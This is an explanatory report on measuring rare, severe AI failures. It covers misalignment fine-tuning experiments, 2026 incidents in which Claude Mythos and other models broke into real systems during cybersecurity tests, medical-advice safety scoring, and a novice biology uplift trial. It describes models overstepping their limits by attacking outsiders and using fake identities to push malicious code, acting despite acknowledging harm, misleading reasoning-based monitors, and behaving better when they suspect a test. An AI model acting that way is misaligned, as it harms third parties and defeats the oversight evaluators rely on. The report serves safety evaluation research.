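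In the Hitler experiment, though, inoculation increased the worst-case rate of misbehaviour. Models trained without it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the questions used the same format as the training data. Inoculated models did so in nearly 100% of answers when the test used that format and included the inoculation prompt.

Developers therefore have good reason to apply one of these remedies in most cases. Deciding whether the treated model is safe to release is harder, because the standard score improves much more than the model's behaviour does. For GPT-4o, mixing in a few helpful conversations cut misalignment by more than 98% on ordinary prompts but by about 60% on prompts with a coding cue. Developers can narrow that gap by also testing on prompts that resemble their training data, and outside evaluators could do the same if developers told them what that data contained.

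## Anthropic's Claude Mythos models: good average scores and rare serious incidents

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers deliberately made models misbehave, and the victims were fictional. In 2026, several commercial models attacked real computer systems during security tests. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's Claude models, especially Claude Mythos 5, whose predecessor had excellent average scores.

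Anthropic released that predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of customers in April 2026. In the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model and also its greatest alignment-related risk. An aligned model reliably acts as its developers intend. Both claims can be true because a model that rarely misbehaves can still do a lot of damage when it does.

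### Fewer failures, higher stakes

Several test results supported the claim about alignment. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on one test of reckless behaviour, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. In a harder test, testers wrote the opening of the model's response. Mythos Preview then did something destructive 18% to 25% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. In its monitoring, Anthropic found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 cases.

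Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same month, explains the company's concern. It rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, sometimes letting it work with little human involvement. The company estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security.

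Expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much damage each failure can do, and how much autonomy people give the model. Suppose the failure rate falls from 25.0% to 0.8%, a 31-fold improvement. If the new model can do ten times as much damage per failure, and people leave three times as much of its work unchecked, expected harm falls by only 4%. If it can do 20 times as much damage, with the same increase in unchecked work, expected harm nearly doubles. These multipliers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for Mythos Preview, but a violation rate doesn't measure either damage per failure or autonomy.

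Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview misbehave to finish difficult tasks, but judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions. It argued partly that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous goals in wide use, though it gave this evidence less weight than before because the jump in capability was unusually large.

Anthropic also had little time to test for rare failures. It ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company, and long tasks with network access were hard to test in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

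Anthropic was similarly reassuring about its next model, Mythos 5. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that expected harm from known misalignment was low and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It listed as a limitation that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and do more harm than expected.

### The incidents of 2026

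After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. Anthropic reported in September that this wider search found nothing else as serious.

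The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate incident in its own work. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models, with 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. The table combines the two sets of incidents.

| Model | Runs with incidents | Tester | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Anthropic | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
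| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Anthropic | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Anthropic | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Anthropic | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | UK AISI | Took 17 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities |
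| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | UK AISI | Took two unauthorised actions |

Here a severe failure means an attack on real people or systems outside the test. This bar is far below the legal thresholds for catastrophe. UK AISI found no real-world harm from the incident in its tests, but a human reviewer rather than a technical barrier stopped the malicious code. The institute also said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

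The test conditions were unusual. All the models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Anthropic had not told them which systems were off limits. UK AISI had allowed internet access deliberately. Some of its exercises contained errors that put the intended solution off limits, but the misconduct also occurred in runs without that problem.

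These conditions make it hard to state an incident rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 43 per million, and a random sample of 1,000 of them would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. In UK AISI's tests, the rate for Mythos 5 was 21%. Anthropic's total covers all runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it faced a hard task with an open connection. Adding hundreds of millions of further transcripts lowers the rate without making any model safer. The 21% is also uncertain, because one agent in UK AISI's tests left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

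Other cases were much less serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that models in internal tests had made use of various misconfigured sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, without compromising anything outside. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also covered minor cases.

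### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. The company also found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

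By September it had investigated further and withdrawn much of this. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. It carried on attacking in most of the repeated attempts, so the single good outcome had made it look safer than it was.

Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when the researchers showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding task. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task.

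Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A developer would need to know this to prevent further incidents, but an incident count alone doesn't show it.

Anthropic said the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported in system cards, but weren't a new kind of misalignment. Earlier cards had described milder recklessness and biased reasoning. If Anthropic is right, the mild failures were a good guide to the kind of serious failure to expect, but their low rates gave little indication of how severe it could be.

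### What models say about harm and what they do

One possible endpoint is the model's own judgement, since a model that recognises that an action would hurt a real person might be expected not to take it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using the transcript of the attack on the software project.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then asked the model about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 steps, while another program simulated the internet.

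After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But even after all 16 edits, it attacked in every observed run. A tester who relied on its answers would have thought it was becoming safer with each edit, although its behavior had not changed. The edits supplied facts that should have made an instruction not to attack unnecessary, but adding a section with that instruction was much more effective. Even then, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

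Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked after acknowledging that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

A model's reasoning about harm may still affect what it does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news article about the UK AISI incident, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun an attack. Interviewing a model before a task would therefore be a poor substitute for observing it during the task.

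Misleading reasoning can also cause automated monitors to miss misconduct. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A low rate of misconduct in monitoring data is therefore less reassuring if the monitor depends on the model's own account of its actions.

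### A frequent step that did not separate the models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the attack was an isolated event. They used an automated process to create 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They recorded how far each of eight models went, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

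All eight models frequently investigated an outside party, which does no harm by itself, but they differed greatly in how often they tried to deliver an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
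| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An evaluator who counted only the common early step would have had little reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5. The researchers could count the severe step without the large samples that rare failures normally require because they had designed scenarios in which it was likely. The resulting rates do not measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

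Opus 5.5's score of 0% is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. If each model had 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. The number of runs is inferred from Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, which implies about 300 or more for that model.

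### When a model suspects a test

A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody will be hurt, so these results can make it look worse than it would be in real use. They can also make it look better if it behaves well because it thinks somebody is testing its alignment.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if the targets were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Some models also make this claim in real use, and Mythos 5 made it while attacking a real person.

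Models suspecting an alignment test is a bigger problem when comparing older models with newer ones. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models were much more suspicious than older ones and attacked much less, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

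A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly lower its measured attack rate. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and in none where it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, its measured rate is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. That looks like a 20-fold improvement on Mythos 5, but the model would still attack just as often when it wasn't suspicious. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, it would have to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs. Needing such a high figure makes it less plausible that suspicion explains the whole drop, but doesn't rule it out, because models don't always put their suspicions into words.

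Evaluators could compare models using only the runs in which neither showed suspicion of being tested. This would be fairer, but there might be few such runs for the newer models, and those runs might offer less tempting opportunities to attack. More realistic tests would help for a while, but eventually a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to recognise most tests.

### Did earlier scores separate the models?

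Anthropic later tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Two other tests that recreated parts of the incidents also compared Mythos 5 with its successors.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Newer Anthropic models |
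|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recreation of its own Mythos 5 incident | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
| UK AISI's 100 scenarios | 60% | 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |

Mythos 5 did worst in every case, so its ranking looks solid. How much better Opus 5 did is much less certain. Opus 5 was less than three times better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's recreation but 60 times better in UK AISI's scenarios. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to matter and could easily be due to chance, even if each model had faced 1,000 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested.

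Anthropic's pre-release audits seem to have missed what made Mythos 5 different, and the company acknowledged that they had not revealed misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When Anthropic measured biased reasoning and recklessness directly, Mythos 5 did unusually badly. The company now uses such tests before release. They will be good at catching a repeat of the same failure, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for, and it expects that other gaps remain.

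### Weighing the explanations

Critics could fairly say that the average scores from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal the risk. The criticism is less fair to the figures in the April system card, which described a different model, Mythos Preview, and which Anthropic published with a warning that greater capability had raised the risk. Anthropic's mistake was closer to underestimating how much harm a known weakness could do.

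Anthropic argues that the conditions were abnormal because ordinary users don't ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says its usual safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. This defence is relevant to deciding whether to release a model with those safeguards, but less relevant to developers' own research or to selected partners, who can use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. UK AISI also found that the misconduct in its tests was not confined to one model or one faulty exercise.

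The idea that conduct improved while the stakes rose fits Mythos Preview better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was both more capable than Anthropic's earlier models and more willing to attack than the others tested, including the less capable Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's successors seem to combine high capability with better conduct, but this evidence comes from the tests in which they were more suspicious.

Two training experiments provide some evidence about the cause. In one, Anthropic knowingly trained a model on 80 real exercises that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. In the other, adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. Cheating in training and attacking outsiders may therefore share a cause,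 at least when there is a lot of cheating. But both experiments measured simulated behaviour, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind its Mythos 5 incident.

Outside reviewers have so far tested Anthropic's arguments more than its models' rates of serious misconduct. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risk, examined the August report in two parts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

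METR had much more access, including extensive unpublished data, when it reviewed the part about AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns automated research and not attacks on outsiders. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts for the incidents in Anthropic's own tests and to let employees share confidential information, which should allow a more direct check on how the models behaved.

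## Medical advice and laboratory work: studies that measured closer to the serious outcome

Most of the AI tests described so far graded text or simulated behaviour, but two studies measured something closer to serious harm. In one, physicians judged how badly each piece of AI medical advice could hurt a patient. In the other, researchers observed whether AI helped novices carry out laboratory work relevant to making a virus.

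### How physicians rated the harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients. They chose 100 of 16,399 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details that could identify the patients.

For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each of the 4,249 actions without seeing one another's ratings. Their nine-point scale reflected both whether the action was appropriate and how much harm a wrong decision would do. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe, and otherwise it dropped to a lower level.

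A model can fail by recommending something dangerous (an error of commission) or by leaving out something necessary (an error of omission). Pass-or-fail refusal benchmarks usually reward a model for saying nothing, but NOHARM counts failing to mention a critical test as an error.

### Rates of severe errors

The first version of the study tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions made up 77% of severe errors but 50% of all harmful errors, so a developer who looked only at the total would underestimate the share of severe errors that came from missing advice.

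The gap between models also grew with severity. The highest count was 2.4 times the lowest for mild errors and 3.4 times the lowest for severe errors. Even if the same models did best on both, the mild count would understate how much they differed in severe errors.

The choice of endpoint determined whether doing nothing ranked above any real model. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always reassured the patient and recommended nothing. It made 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, fewer than the roughly 40 made by each of the two worst real models. But it made at least one severe error in 29% of cases, a higher share than for any real model. Counting affected cases is more useful when one severe error is enough to ruin a patient's outcome.

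A study revised in 2026 tested 20 language models and four clinical tools on cases reconstructed from real ones, with 1,000 variants. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

More caution did not always make models safer. Wu and colleagues tried prompts that made models more or less willing to recommend actions of doubtful value. Greater willingness raised the safety score of GPT-5, which had started out more cautious, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who chose prompts for both models by how rarely they led to doubtful advice would have made GPT-5 less safe.

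### How much a mild error counts

The first version's safety score adds up the weighted errors in each case and caps the total at the weight of one severe error:

safety = 1 − min(*w*_severe, total weighted errors) / *w*_severe

The revision uses a somewhat different score, with weights of 1 for mild errors, 8 for moderate errors and 24 for severe errors. With those weights, the formula above would give a score of 50% to a case with one moderate and four mild errors, and zero to any case with a severe error.

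Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the models' ranking. A stable ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that patients would consider 24 mild errors to be as bad as one severe error. With a weight of 24, the invented model B would rank above model A, even though B had severe failures far more often.

### What general benchmarks predict about medical safety

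Safety scores correlated at 0.61 with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. They did not correlate significantly with MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

At a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64, the benchmark accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. A hospital that took two of these models at random and bought the one with the higher benchmark score would get the safer one about 71% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. The benchmark is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but much less useful for choosing between two strong models, whose scores are usually close. The correlation is also uncertain. With 31 models, the 95% confidence interval for 0.61 runs from about 0.33 to 0.79.

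A regulator can infer even less, because a correlation doesn't measure how often any model gives dangerous advice. The correlation could be the same even if every model were too dangerous to approve. It also doesn't show that training a model to do better on GPQA Diamond would make its medical advice safer.

### Comparison with physicians

Ten internists answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The comparison may favor the models because the researchers used eight language models to draw up the lists of actions, so the lists may have covered models' ideas better than physicians'.

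The revision added a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases and had help from GPT-5.4 on two. AI help reduced the potential harm in their plans. The physicians' own plans combined with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so the physicians had useful ideas that were missing from GPT-5.4's recommendations.

Neither version of NOHARM measured what happened to patients. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of real clinical events. A doctor may catch a dangerous recommendation, or may accept it because the model is usually right. The cases were also more puzzling than routine visits, so the figures could be lower in everyday use. NOHARM still measures a surrogate, but inferring severe harm from it requires fewer assumptions than inferring it from a refusal rate.

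### A trial of novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the step from text to harm is longer, because a person has to make the instructions work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in mid-2025, using low-risk materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

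The trial's preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, published by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that failing any one of these tasks would prevent someone from making a virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
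| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Preliminary task | 82% | 78% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI making novices either much less successful or more than twice as successful.

Results on individual steps looked better for AI. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. A pooled analysis, planned after the researchers saw how few people had finished, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably helped a little, but the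 trial didn't establish this.

### The floor effect

When an endpoint is so hard that almost nobody in either group reaches it, a real difference between the groups is hard to detect. Researchers call this a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With completion near 6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12.3%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would require about 400 people in each group.

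The problem is worse if AI helps with only one task. If it raised success on the first core task by as much as the trial suggests but had no effect on the other two, completion of all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. Detecting that rise would take more than 4,000 people in each group, compared with about 200 for the improvement in the first task alone.

Evaluators can avoid floor effects by measuring single steps, giving people more time or recruiting people with more skill, but each option changes what the study measures. Active Site acknowledges that single tasks measure less directly whether someone could complete the whole process, and a trial of trained biologists would provide little evidence about novices.

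### Why knowledge tests had suggested more

Before the trial, AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a separate, entirely computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

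Forecasters expected the advantage to carry over. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%.

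Knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a bad answer can often recognise it and ask again. Novices may not know what to ask, and no written answer can give them manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial may instead have understated what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People with more practice, or with software built around the models, might have done better. But participants who used AI more did not succeed more often on the first core task, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't have changed the result.

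*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of participants' conversations and notebooks, complicates both explanations. It examined a planning step that required no manual skill. The original trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but many had requested several options that happened to include the right ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went on to the practical work with a choice that could have succeeded, and 12 of those succeeded.

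The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, though people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Wrong advice from the models explains some of the failures that observers had attributed to lack of skill. The reanalysis also shows a weakness in single-step endpoints, since this one counted nearly twice as many successes as there were.

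### Added human capability as the measure of misuse

Researchers call the ability that a person gains from using AI "uplift". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that it should be a core measure of AI safety. Even a workable answer to a harmful request adds little risk if anyone could find it in a library. Uplift shows whether the model changes what a person can do. They define it as

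*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-only results help show whether people are contributing anything or just passing on the model's answers.

They also recommend choosing in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By that standard, the laboratory trial was informative, because its confidence interval excludes a fivefold increase. If completion without AI is 6.6%, about 53 people per group are enough for a 95% chance of detecting an increase that large. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling. Statistics can't settle whether a doubling is tolerable, because that is a judgement about severe harm.

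The ratio becomes unreliable when few people succeed. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the trial's ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, as a sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. But if 1% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial of this size would still produce an infinite ratio about a quarter of the time, even though the model gave no help. Reporting the number of successes in each group would make such flukes easier to spot.

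Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so these trials use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. That is a low bar, because at an R² of 0.25 typical prediction errors would still be 87% as large as without the substitute. Nobody can check how well even the most dangerous ethical task predicts an actual attack.

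Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate that step instead. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore considered the trial relevant to catastrophic risk but expected that risk to rise much less than novices' success rate. These figures are opinions about a rare event rather than measurements, and they include outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents.

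### Trials and newer models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that one leading set of biology questions cost even more to develop, at $2.9 million, but companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Medical trials also lag behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

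Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He limits this to releases a company can reverse, for example by tightening safeguards after a bad result. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores between trials. Estimating the relationship between scores and uplift would take many trials with different models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants, so there is still far too little data to estimate the relationship reliably.

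The 2025 result is already a poor guide to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could show more uplift. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. After seeing the 2025 results, however, forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. Nobody has yet published a large trial of whether AI helps trained biologists do dangerous laboratory work, and Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run.

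Developers still make release decisions with much smaller studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, ten using the company's Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, a rival model. No one tested the plans in a laboratory. The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, which suggests that releasing Beam would give little extra help to novices who can already use Kimi K3. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model adds to what novices could do with the internet alone. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

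## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Only nine people in the laboratory trial completed every core task, and many safety tests record no severe failures. Evaluators can still calculate how much such a result should change their opinion of a model and measure how close the model came to failing. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can also deliberately make failures more common, then correct their estimate for the increase.

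### What a clean test is worth

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test. Someone deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses.

Suppose a model's harm rate is either *p*_u, which would be unacceptable, or a lower rate *p*_s, which would be acceptable. Dividing the chance of a clean test, (1 − *p*)^*n*, at the unacceptable rate by the chance at the acceptable one gives

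Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*_u) / (1 − *p*_s)]^*n*

Evaluators update the odds that the model is unacceptable by multiplying them by Λ₀. A value of 1 means the test provided no evidence either way, and a value near zero is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the worse model has a 0.5% chance of a clean test and the better one a 7.4% chance, so Λ₀ is 0.073. After a clean test, someone who started with even odds should put the chance that the model is the worse one at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean test are 59% and 77%, so Λ₀ is 0.77 and the same person's estimate would drop only from 50% to 44%.

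Solving for *n* gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*_u) / (1 − *p*_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*_u − *p*_s)

With the same halving, reducing the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1%, and 460,514 at 0.001%. The invented model A has a severe-failure rate of 0.001%.

The right value of τ depends on what is at stake. Kaur sets it at 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and *O* is the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a delay and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. If it is a million times as harmful, τ is 0.000001, but the number of prompts, *n*, only triples because it depends on the logarithm of τ. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies *n* by ten, so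 rarity is a much bigger obstacle than the size of the harm.

### When one failure outweighs a clean test

If the test instead finds exactly one failure, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (*p*_u / *p*_s) × [(1 − *p*_u) / (1 − *p*_s)]^(*n* − 1)

The table shows how each result of a 520-prompt test changes the odds that the model has the higher of the two rates.

| Harm rates compared | No failures | One failure |
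|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divides the odds by 13.7 | Divides the odds by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Divides the odds by 3.7 | Divides the odds by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divides the odds by 1.3 | Multiplies the odds by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divides the odds by 1.03 | Multiplies the odds by 1.95 |

In the top row, even a single failure is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times. The same is true whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. As harm gets rarer, a clean test becomes less surprising and a failure more so. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and below that a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test.

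These thresholds depend on comparing a rate with half that rate, so one failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate. For severe harm, the acceptable rate may be far lower. If evaluators are choosing between one failure in 1,000 prompts and one in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 60, while a clean test of the same length divides them by only 1.7. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean results can rule out.

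### Prompts that are not independent

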